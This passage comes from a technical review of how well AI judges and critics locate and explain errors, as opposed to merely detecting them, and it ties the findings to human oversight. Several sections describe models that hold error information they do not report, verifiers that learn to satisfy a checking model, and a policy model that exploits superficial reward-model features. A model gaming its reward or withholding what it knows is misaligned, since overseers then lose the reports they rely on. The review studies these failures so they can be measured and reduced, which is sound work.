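In 2022, Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure the problem, using OpenAI models that are now outdated. They compared the models' ability to write answers (G, for generator), tell good answers from poor ones (D, for discriminator) and say what is wrong with an answer (C, for critique).

If one model gave the verdicts and another wrote the critiques, a gap between the two might only mean that the second model was weaker. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained each model on all these tasks together. For flawed answers, they put the verdict and the critique in a single training example, so the model learned to output that there was a flaw and then describe it. If the model could recognize a mistake in one task, it should then have been able to use that knowledge in the others.

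The three abilities produce different kinds of output, so the researchers measured each one by the quality of the answers it leads to:

- G is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- D is the quality of the best of N answers according to the model's own yes-or-no score for whether an answer has flaws.
- C is the quality of the best of N answers according to critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe valid criticism wins.

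The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C. In the main results, N was 2.

For example, suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, so G is 60%. If it writes two answers to each question, both are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the yes-or-no score picks the right answer in 80% of those mixed pairs, D is 36% + 0.8 × 48%, or about 74%. If the critiques pick it in 70% of them, C is 36% + 0.7 × 48%, or about 70%. The gap between D and C is then about 5 points, half the difference between 80% and 70%, because the choice only matters in the mixed pairs, which are about half of all pairs. These gaps therefore aren't comparable with the detection-localization gaps in earlier sections.

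The method improves on comparing accuracies because it needs no cut-off for calling an answer flawed. It also compares answers to the same question, so a model can't raise its score merely by detecting that a question is hard.

The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and people judged the results. For the other four tasks, a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

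| Task | What the critique has to give | D minus C |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing one aspect of a text | A flaw, described in words | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds | A condition that fails | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: answering two questions about a passage | The question with the wrong answer, and the right answer | Negative |
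| Alphabetizing words | Two neighbouring words in the wrong order, or a missing or extra word | Negative |

In the four program-checked tasks, a critique has to identify a particular place, so C there is close to a measure of localization.

Larger models didn't clearly close the gap. For summaries, it stayed about the same across five model sizes. It may have shrunk for most of the other tasks, but it tended to widen for RACE. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even their largest models probably had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. Later researchers have used probes to look for such knowledge inside models.

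Some of that knowledge may have been about who wrote a summary rather than about its flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could recognize writers by their style, and that some people wrote worse summaries than others. A verdict based on style would often be right without identifying any flaw.

### Why the gap can be negative

In these tasks, a negative gap probably arises because the person or program checking the critiques did some of the model's work, rather than because the model explains flaws better than it notices them.

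Suppose a model has written one right and one wrong answer, and its yes-or-no score is the same for both. D then picks the right one 50% of the time. C requires the model to criticize both answers, whether or not it has detected a flaw in either. Its critique of the right answer is always false, so the checker rejects it. Suppose its critique of the wrong answer is a guess that is correct 40% of the time. In those cases, the checker confirms the critique and C picks the right answer. In the other 60%, neither critique is valid and C chooses at random. C therefore picks the right answer 70% of the time, although the model can't detect which answer is wrong.

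Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would become positive if the model had to rate its own critiques, but they didn't test this on those tasks. They also describe the effect as a real advantage of involving a person. That seems right, but only when the work is easy enough for a person to tell whether a critique is valid.

A negative gap can also have less artificial causes. Writing a critique may help a model think, and writing many critiques uses more computation than giving a single score. For summaries, C rose when people judged eight critiques per answer instead of one, but it still seemed to fall short of D. In another test, the model had to choose between an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one. It picked the honest summary less often when it used ratings of its own best critiques than when it used its plain yes-or-no score, however many critiques it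 wrote.

### Useful critiques and invented flaws

The critiques helped people despite the gap. Labelers who were shown eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it than labelers without help. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

More reported flaws could mean that people had accepted false critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries say which flaw they had hidden and judge whether the flaws labelers reported were valid. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the reported flaws valid with critiques and 73% without, so the critiques hardly changed the share of false reports. But more than a quarter of the reports were invalid in both conditions, which a score based on how many summaries people flagged would not have shown.

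The evaluation of CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 critic for code, accounted more explicitly for false critiques. Contractors had planted the bugs, so McAleese and colleagues could check whether a critique described a known one. But that check alone would reward a critic that listed every conceivable problem. They compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that contains only two minor quibbles. The first is more useful but less accurate. They therefore had contractors record separately whether a critique contained any invented bugs or nitpicks.

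A critic that catches more real bugs usually also invents more. Suppose its most confident comment on a program has an 80% chance of describing a real bug, its second a 50% chance and its third a 20% chance. If it makes only the first comment, it reports an average of 0.8 real bugs and 0.2 invented ones. If it makes all three, it reports an average of 1.5 of each. The rate at which a critic catches bugs therefore means little unless we also know how many it invents.

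### Comparing explanations with those of experts

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das et al., 2024) tested whether judges' explanations were reliable when the errors occurred naturally. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three kinds of task, such as checking a claim against evidence. Fourteen experts spent about 90 hours labelling the errors. The researchers read the explanations five judges gave for 60 of GPT-4's responses.

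The open models often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave better reasons but still made mistakes, especially about math problems that a model had written on request.

Luck probably accounts for many of the right verdicts with wrong reasons. When Llama 2 70B judged GPT-4's responses to the claim-checking task, 62% of its flags were correct, but 63% of all the responses contained an error, so flagging at random would have been right about as often. A judge like that will often be right about a response without having found an error in it. Small changes to the prompt also affected the verdicts. Listing "error" as the first option instead of the second raised the share of errors flagged by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the prompt's wording, although the strongest models changed little.

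On the same responses, a newer version of GPT-4 was right in 95% of the cases it flagged but caught only 12% of the errors. For judges like this, missed errors were a much bigger problem than wrong reasons.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) scored verdicts and reasons on the same items, which makes the two easier to compare than in Saunders and colleagues' framework. One of its datasets has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. Experts reviewed the flawed solutions and revised most of them so that the errors would fool a non-expert. Each judge called a solution correct or flawed and described any errors it found. A Claude model then decided whether the description matched the expert's first error. The "given flagged" column below assumes a judge named the right error only in solutions it flagged.

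| Science solutions | Flagged | Right error named | Gap (points) | Right error named, given flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 42 | 56% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 34 | 65% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 27 | 71% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34 | 55% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 37 | 46% | 46% |

The gaps and the high false-alarm rates are similar to those for locating wrong steps in *C2-Faith*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged almost every flawed solution, but also most of the sound ones.

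On a second dataset, of medical exam questions that GPT-4 had answered, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 38 of the 160 flawed answers, but its explanation matched the clinician's in only 8 cases. False alarms can't explain this result, because the model flagged none of the 62 sound answers. It may have answered each question itself, flagged GPT-4's answer when the two differed, and then made up a reason. Another clinician who did the same task flagged 44% of the flawed answers and gave a matching explanation for about 34% of all the flawed answers, so this clinician could usually identify a problem after noticing one.

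Part of the gap comes from the labels. In an updated version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the best judge of the science solutions named the right error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When OpenAI's o3 also saw the correct solution and knew which of the two was flawed, its description of the first error matched the expert's in 79%. The remaining 21% must include errors whose starting point is debatable and descriptions that the grading model wrongly marked as not matching.

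The same project tested whether judges notice when someone else reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. GPT-4 had written arguments about whether programs worked, and annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 that reached the correct verdict. Some of those arguments came from prompts that revealed the verdict, so a judge that isn't told the verdict might make flawed arguments less often.

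Newer judges then had to explain what was wrong with the arguments. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, the best judge's explanation matched the annotators' 77% of the time, compared with 60% for human experts. When the verdict was right and only the reasoning was flawed, the best judge matched 40% of the time and the experts 26%. The low human scores suggest that many of these flaws are debatable, but a correct verdict also seems to make a bad reason harder to notice, a pattern Recchia and colleagues saw when they read through the common failures.

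Among the newer judges in Kong and colleagues' tests on proofs, GPT-5.5 still gave an unacceptable justification for a sizeable share of its rejections, while Claude Opus 4.8 seldom did.

### Training a judge to cite real problems

Training can fail to remove wrong reasons, and it can also cause them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen with a verifier, a judge trained to assess mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the issues it finds, then scores the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one.

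At first, the verifier's reward depended only on its score and on using the required format, so the reward didn't favor real issues over invented ones. It was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's. If the expert scores a proof 0, a verifier that also scores it 0 gets the full reward of 1, even if the gap it reports doesn't exist. A verifier that finds the real error but treats it as minor and scores the proof 0.5 gets a reward of only 0.5.

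Shao and colleagues added a second verifier to check the first one's analysis. Experts rated a set of analyses by whether the cited issues existed and justified the score, and the researchers trained the second verifier to predict those ratings, again from 0 to 1. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's rating. In the example, the analysis with the invented gap would get a rating of 0 and so a reward of 0. If the analysis with the real error got a rating of 0.5, because the issue was real but the score too generous, its reward would be 0.25, so the first verifier would earn more by finding the real error than by guessing the right score.

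The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. A test of the scores alone would have shown no improvement.

However, the second verifier produced both of those ratings. Because the first verifier was trained to satisfy the second, some of the increase may come from learning what the second accepts. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after this training would be better evidence. The second verifier also checks only the issues that an analysis cites, so an analysis that reports one fatal error and misses two others could still get a high rating.

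Checking a cited issue is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues could label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and each analysis that reports a problem is checked repeatedly to see whether the problem is real. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported issue is confirmed, the proof gets the top score of 1. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

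They used the same idea to train the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore based about a quarter of its reward on its self-assessment, which had to give an accurate score and cite real issues. When the final model couldn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real issues in its own proof.

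### Reward models that choose well and explain badly

A reward model judges answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. Many newer reward models compare two answers and write a rationale before choosing one. Choosing between answers is a different task from finding an error in one, but it also has two possible verdicts, and a model can reach the right one for a bad reason.

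*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares judging pairs of answers with solving math problems. Models very rarely reached a correct math answer through invalid reasoning, but they often chose the preferred answer of a pair while giving a flawed critique. The paper's explanation is that a math problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. With two options, a guess is right half the time. The contrast may be smaller for harder math problems, where ProcessBench showed that correct answers often come with a wrong step.

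*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong reason. In the paper's example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model rightly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The table gives results for HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs that human experts compared. The last column is the share of correct choices whose rationale missed the main reasons in a reference rationale.

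| | Correct choices | Correct choices with a mismatched rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The models differ by less than 6 points in their choices but by more than 50 in their rationales. Gemini 3 Pro's result can't be compared fairly with the others, though, because the model also wrote the reference rationales and graded the matches. It based the HelpSteer3 references on comments from human reviewers. For two other sets it was told only which answer was supposed to be better, and its own mismatch rate on those sets fell below 2%. Lai and colleagues did check its grading against human annotators. They also say that reasoning before answering reduces mismatches, but DeepSeek-V3.2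 had more mismatches with reasoning than without on all three sets.

Bad rationales may matter even to a developer who uses only the judge's verdicts. Lai and colleagues trained the same small model twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, and the reward kept rising in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues think it had learned to exploit superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded. That is plausible, but two reward models can differ in many ways besides their rationales.

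*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons with those of human experts. The researchers split the experts' comments on each pair of answers into separate points and measured what share of them a judge covered in a list of five reasons. In one case, a user asked for ads of at most 100 characters for something called Tips. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer. o3 noted that the other answer exceeded the limit and never mentioned Tips, and it covered three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini covered none. It praised the better answer for describing its own ads as "Under 100 Characters", without checking their length.

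The best of 19 models covered only about 40% of the experts' points. Missing the other 60% isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge can have good reasons that the experts didn't list. Wang and colleagues call right choices made for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results don't show any intention to deceive.

Their most useful finding is that rewarding a model only for correct choices made its reasons less specific. Before training, most of its reasons cited concrete evidence, such as the exact location of an error. Afterwards, more of them were statements like "the code has a logical error", which could be true but doesn't help anyone find the error. The share of the experts' points that the model covered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

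Rewarding the model for both the choice and the reasons raised coverage to 37%, and nearly all of its reasons then cited evidence. It also chose more accurately on two other benchmarks than a model trained on choices alone. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work, because the model then made choices that contradicted them.

This training needs a list of human reasons for every example, which is expensive. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) do without these lists by checking whether a rationale is valid and supports its own verdict. If several attempts reach the same correct verdict, the model learns to prefer the better-justified ones. This also made its choices depend less on which answer came first. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by up to 14.8 percentage points.

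## Why the location gets lost and how it can be recovered

A judge that correctly calls a solution flawed but names the wrong step may have failed in one of three ways. It may have based its verdict on an overall impression and never identified a location. It may have had the location internally but left it out of its answer. Or it may have stopped at the first step that looked suspicious and never reached the real error. The difference matters because no prompt can extract a location the judge never had.

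### Verdicts from overall cues

A model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads or writes, can predict a wrong answer before there is an error to locate. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to predict whether a model's solution to a math problem would end in a wrong answer. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random wrong solution higher than a random right one, so guessing gets 0.5. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached 0.79 from the first step alone, while a classifier that read the words of that step reached 0.59. A verdict based on such a signal would often be right, but it couldn't include a location, because the model usually hadn't made the error yet.

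Much of this signal probably reflects how difficult the problem is. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among twelve solutions to the same problem, it picked a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The probe did capture some information about individual solutions, since wrong solutions scored higher on average than right ones to the same problem.

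*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on both detecting and locating errors in solutions by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe for wrong final answers reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, slightly better than a classifier that used text features.

To get locations, they stopped each wrong solution at many points and had the model continue several times from each one. They counted a solution as unrecoverable from the first step where at most 10% of continuations reached the right answer, both from that step and from every later one. In ten runs on the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step never beat a rule based only on the solution's length. The rule always guesses the same fraction of the way through the solution, which works fairly well because the step usually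 comes late.

The detection probe also did worst on errors with a definite location. In the larger model, it missed 81% of the solutions that became unrecoverable partway through, but only 47% of those the model could still have recovered at every point tested. A probe trained differently missed more of the recoverable solutions instead, so this may not be a general property of the activations.

Despite these results, the activations may still contain information about the error's location. Averaging several location probes beat the length rule in one of two versions. The labels were also noisy, with only 4 to 16 continuations per point. For about half of the solutions, the researchers read the final step's activations from an earlier step.

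Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used one score to both detect and locate failures in agent runs. They measured how far the activations at each step were from those in successful runs. They used the largest distance to decide whether to flag a run, and the step with that distance as the location, which is the same rule as in the toy model of fair comparisons. The score detected failed customer-service runs with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for transcript length. But on three sets of failed runs, it picked the labelled step in only 12 to 53% of runs, while always picking the last step was right in 67 to 96%.

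That comparison is harsh, because in most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labels mark the point where it did. In one set of 596 failures, Naagarajan and Streif could identify an action that made the task impossible in only 66, so the other 530 may have no real error location for a judge to find.

### A location that never reaches the answer

The best evidence that judges can encode an error's location without reporting it comes from Zheng and colleagues' October 2026 study of failure attribution. They gave transcripts from Who&When to seven small open models and recorded the activations at the end of every step. A linear probe then scored each step as w·x + b, where x is the step's activations and w and b are learned from labelled runs. The highest-scoring step was the probe's prediction.

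With Qwen 7B, the probe identified the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model itself identified it in 11 to 14%, depending on the prompt. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

They then tried to close the gap by grafting, which links attention heads that seem to locate the failing step to heads that produce the answer. Attention heads are parts of the model that move information from one place in the text to another.

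1. They looked for heads that, just before the model answers, most often give the labelled failing step more attention than any other step. They kept up to five of these locator heads.
2. They looked for the heads that contribute most directly to the step number the model outputs, whether or not that number is right. They kept up to five of these writer heads.
3. On a new transcript, each locator head votes for the step it attends to most. The method then pushes the writer heads towards the number of the winning step.

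The push replaces a writer head's output z with z + β(‖Z‖/‖v‖)v, where v is the direction that most favours the chosen number, ‖Z‖ is the size of the combined output of all heads in that layer, and β sets the strength. Choosing the locator heads requires labels, but new transcripts don't need them.

The table averages the scores of the seven models, using the best of three prompts for each. The last row comes from Naagarajan and Streif, who measured how often always naming the same step gives the right answer. They used all of Who&When, while the other rows use about half.

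| Right step named | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 18% | 8% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 24% |
| Grafting | 31% | 21% |
| Always the same step | 26% | 13% |

Grafting clearly beats prompting, but it's only about 5 points better than always naming the second step of a short run. A head that always attended to the second step would be right about a quarter of the time, so the method might choose it as a locator even though it doesn't respond to errors. Some of the improvement may come from learning where failures usually occur. Zheng and colleagues could check this by replacing the heads' vote with a fixed vote for the second step.

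Grafting may work partly because it changes only which step number a model outputs, a much smaller task than repairing the model's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error signal to get better solutions, and none helped much. Steering the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. In one test, blending in activations from a correct solution reduced accuracy from 65% to 0%.

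There is also behavioural evidence that models leave errors unreported. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and then asked the model to audit that reasoning. They used only tasks in which the model hadn't corrected the claim unprompted. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 17% of 30 math tasks. When they also presented the claim as a stored memory from an outside source, the model rejected it in 70%. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 percentage points, so drawing attention to the claim doesn't fully explain the improvement.

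The models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. A judge of the library exercise could similarly arrive at $146 without saying that step 3 is wrong. The experiment shows that models can fail to object to a claim they are able to check. But the copied claim pointed the model to what it should check, so the experiment doesn't show that models can find the error unaided.

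### Does a probe show what the model knows?

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a linear probe tests whether activations contain some information, whether or not the model uses it. A probe trained on labelled failing steps may be learning to locate the failures itself. The activations might record that a step contains a failed search or a change of plan, and the probe might then learn from the labels that such steps are often the failing ones. In that case, the model would have represented the clues but not worked out which step failed.

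Position can't explain all of the probes' success. For Qwen 7B, the probe located the error in 30 of 63 short runs (47.6%), while always naming the second step would be right in about 16. But Zheng and colleagues trained a separate probe at two places in every layer, which makes 56 probes for this model, and they don't explain how they chose which one to report. Choosing the one that did best on the test runs could have raised the reported accuracy by several percentage points. They also don't compare the probes with a classifier that reads only the words of each step.

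*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) did make that comparison, on a different set of 163 failed runs, AFTraj. The probe read the activations of Qwen3-8B.

| First faulty turn named | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 78% | 31% |
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 66% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 64% | 55% |

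The probe was best on planted errors, but a simple classifier could recognize most of those from their wording. On natural failures, the prompted judges did much better than the probe. Those judges are larger models than Qwen3-8B, so their better results don't show whether Qwen3-8B had more information than it reported. The kind of task may also explain part of the probe's drop from planted to natural errors. All the coding failures had planted errors, and among the 68 agentic failures, the probe's scores on planted and natural errors differed by only 8.5 points, which could be chance.

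This objection applies less to signals from models never trained on error locations. One such signal comes from translation metrics such as COMET, which output a single score for a sentence. In 2023, Rei and colleagues traced these scores back to individual words and found that the influential words tended to be ones that annotators had marked as errors. The metrics had evidently used information about specific errors, even though their output gave no location.

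*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable signal for agents. The researchers compare a model after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, with an earlier version. For each token, they calculate β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), where π and π₀ are the probabilities the later and earlier versions give to token a after the text s. A low value means that training made the token less likely. They combine the values for each step and blame the step with the lowest score. On Who&When's long runs, this came close to the performance of AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find failing steps. However, the researchers chose how to combine the token values separately for each task, which may make the result look better than it is.

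Some recent probes test for hallucinations step by step. Subhnil and colleagues cite one by Alvarez and Baheri (2026) that uses the geometry of activations to identify the first invalid step. Their own result is consistent with this, because a step can be invalid without making the solution unrecoverable. This suggests that probes may find a local mistake more easily than a step whose importance depends on what happens later.

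Activations often contain information that could help locate the error but is missing from the model's answer. It is still unclear whether the model has already combined this information to identify the location, so the evidence does not show that the model knows where the error is and fails to report it.

### Stopping at the first suspicious step

A judge that stops reading too soon should tend to place the error too early. The judges in *C2-Faith* tended to do this, and false alarms on earlier steps could explain much of the gap between how well they detected errors and how well they located them.

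Naagarajan and Streif saw the same tendency in GPT-4o. In 32 failed runs of at least six steps, it blamed one of the first two steps 18 times and named the labelled step only six times. But it may have misunderstood which step to name, because the labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up and the prompt didn't explain this. When the researchers added the explanation for another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another, and its answers moved later in the run. A judge that looks for the root cause can therefore name too early a step even if it has read the whole run.

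Some judges instead point to a place after the first error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found this when models had to quote the first mistake in their own ordinary, unnumbered reasoning. Stopping early can't explain this pattern, but as in *Hard2Verify*, the first error may be harder to notice than its consequences.

The three explanations probably apply to different cases. Stopping early fits judges that raise many false alarms and must name the first wrong step. Relying on overall cues fits verdicts where the task was obviously too hard for the model that attempted it. Failing to report a known error fits models that recalculate an answer without commenting on the old one.

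### Building a location out of verdicts

Comparing the work with a corrected copy or running the code can help a judge locate an error, but these aren't always possible. A more general method is to ask the judge for several verdicts and work out the error's location from them.

Suppose a 16-step solution contains one error. The judge reads the first eight steps and decides whether they contain it. If they do, the judge next reads the first four; if not, it reads the first twelve. Each verdict halves the number of steps that could contain the error, so four verdicts leave only one.

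All four verdicts have to be right. If each is right 90% of the time, the search succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the accuracy of each verdict to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. The search then succeeds 89% of the time but takes 12 queries instead of four.

The 89% depends on the judge's mistakes being independent. If the judge misreads the same equation every time, repeating the question doesn't help. If half of its mistakes are like this, 5% of questions get the wrong answer however often one asks, and the search with majority votes succeeds about 79% of the time.

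Some verdicts are also harder than others. For the last one, the judge always has to distinguish two neighbouring steps, and an error may not yet have visible consequences where the judge stops reading. If accuracy is 90% for the first two verdicts but 75% for the last two, a single search succeeds only 46% of the time.

False alarms can do even more damage. In *C2-Faith*, o4-mini flagged 94% of altered solutions and 40% of sound ones. If it had the same rates on every partial solution, its average accuracy would be 77%, and the search would succeed in 35% of cases. Shorter passages should raise fewer false alarms. If false alarms are equally likely at every step, the estimate rises to about 57%. That is still below the 68% that o4-mini achieved by naming the step directly, although the solutions it judged were typically a little shorter than 16 steps.

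Halving also assumes that once an error has occurred, every longer passage contains it. That holds for the first wrong step in a proof, but it can fail for an agent, which may undo an earlier mistake. The search always ends at some step, even if the solution is sound, so the judge must first determine reliably whether the solution contains an error.

Halving a transcript to find the error has had mixed results on Who&When, but there the judges chose which half contained the error instead of judging the work up to a given point.

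Subhnil and colleagues tested a search that uses continuations instead of the judge's verdicts. The model continues the solution from a given point, and the search measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. The search came within two steps of the unrecoverable step in 80.4% of cases, checking only 6.6 points per solution on average.

But the test used the same continuations that had produced the labels, so it tests only the search, not whether the labels are right. With four to eight continuations per point, the search would need roughly 26 to 53 continuations per solution. It also needs the correct final answer, which a continuation can reach through bad reasoning.

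### Writing in numbered thoughts

Samanta and colleagues make errors easier to locate by changing how a model writes its solution. They prompt the model to write one thought at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the final answer is wrong, the model identifies the first wrong thought. The system then goes back to the thought before it, and the model continues from there.

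The tests covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on math, science and common-sense questions. The main measure was how often the part that the system kept was free of errors, which was 60 to 80% with numbered thoughts and 30 to 45% with ordinary reasoning. Continuing from an error-free beginning was also two to four times as likely to produce a right answer.

The measure penalizes only answers that place the error too late, so a model that always placed it in its first thought would get a perfect score. Samanta and colleagues therefore checked how far each answer was from the reference location, and found that the larger models' answers clustered around it instead of being systematically early.

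The reference locations are less reliable. They came from three other language models, and when those disagreed, the researchers took the earliest answer. All three agreed on the exact thought in only 51% of cases. On ordinary reasoning, they agreed in 58% of cases even when answers could differ by a tenth of the solution's length. Taking the earliest answer shifts the reference earlier, and the shift is largest where the models disagree most. This could overstate how late the tested models placed errors, especially on ordinary reasoning, and so exaggerate the benefit of numbering.

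The two conditions also used different solutions. Writing one thought at a time can change the reasoning, so the errors may have been easier to find for reasons other than the numbering. A cleaner test would add numbers to existing solutions without changing the words.

The method raised accuracy by 20 to 40% when an outside check identified the wrong answers for the models. When the models had to check their own answers once per round, the method made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones.

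Asking for a location helped to identify some of those mistaken verdicts, because a verdict may well be a false alarm if the judge can't locate the error. Sometimes a model called its solution wrong but couldn't find a wrong thought. Runs that ended this way had spoiled 51% of the answers that were originally right and fixed only 2% of those that were wrong. Samanta and colleagues changed the system to return the original answer in these cases and when it ran out of attempts. It then fixed more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round.

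### Training judges on locations

Developers can also train a judge to locate errors by rewarding it for naming the right place. AgenTracer, the 8-billion-parameter model that Oh and colleagues used for comparison, was trained this way, through reinforcement learning, to locate errors in agent runs. The table gives its results on Who&When as Naagarajan and Streif report them, alongside those of an ordinary reasoning model of the same size that they tested themselves.

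| Right step named | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer, given the task's correct answer | 43% | – |
| AgenTracer, without the correct answer | 37% | – |
| AgenTracer, condition not specified | – | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 21% | 14% |
| Always the same step | 26% | 13% |

On short runs, AgenTracer does much better than both comparisons. On long runs, it scores 21%, or 12 of 58, while always naming the last step would get seven right. Naagarajan and Streif found that this difference could be due to chance. They couldn't run AgenTracer because its weights aren't public. The best large models of 2026 do better than AgenTracer on both kinds of run without special training, so its main remaining advantage is that it is smaller.

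Training on locations can go badly wrong if a pattern in the data reveals the labels. Xu and Gao trained ordinary language models, using labelled examples instead of reinforcement learning, on runs of a text-game agent with one planted error each. In 310 of 311 runs, the method of planting the error accidentally made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, leaving only actions in later steps. A program could therefore find the error without reading the reasoning.

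The trained judges scored 99.7 to 100%, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error without changing the error. Two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge lost 98 and 99 points, and two versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge lost 31 and 36. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model had lost 4.5 points from the same change. The training had taught the judges to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

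Reinforcement learning wouldn't prevent this, because a judge that exploits the pattern gets the same reward as one that finds the error. Developers need to test a trained judge on natural errors, or at least on errors planted in a different way.

### Cost and gain

The gains below come from different tests and aren't comparable with one another, but the costs are.

| Method | What it requires | Cost for each item | Gain in location |
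|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | Access to the model's internals and some labelled runs | About one extra pass through the model | 18% to 31% on short agent runs |
| Halving with a judge | A judge with few false alarms | 4 queries for 16 steps, or 12 with majority votes | 66% or 89% success in theory |
| Search with continuations | The correct answer and the model that wrote the solution | Roughly 26 to 53 continuations | 80% within two steps, on its own labels |
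| Numbered thoughts | Control over how the solution is written | One model call per thought | Error-free beginnings rise from 30–45% to 60–80% |
| Training on locations | Many labelled errors | One reply from a small model, after the cost of training | 37–43% on short agent runs, compared with 21% for an untrained model of the same size |

Numbered thoughts are probably the best starting point for a developer who controls the model that writes the work, because using them requires no labels or access to the model's internals. Someone who receives finished work can still number its steps, but nobody has shown that this alone helps as much.

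Halving is worth trying on long work if the judge rarely flags sound passages. A developer can easily measure this on work known to be correct. If the judge raises many false alarms, reducing them should come first, since halving's extra queries give it more chances to go wrong. Grafting and AgenTracer make most sense for small models that check large numbers of runs. For a few important failures, it is simpler to ask a stronger judge.

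## What the gap means for human oversight of AI

A judge that can't locate errors is still useful for some jobs. Filtering training data, choosing the best of several answers and rewarding a model for a correct final result require only a verdict. Tyen and colleagues found that repairing the work goes much better when the error's location is given. Locations are also needed to reward individual steps during training and to let people check the judge's complaint without rereading everything.

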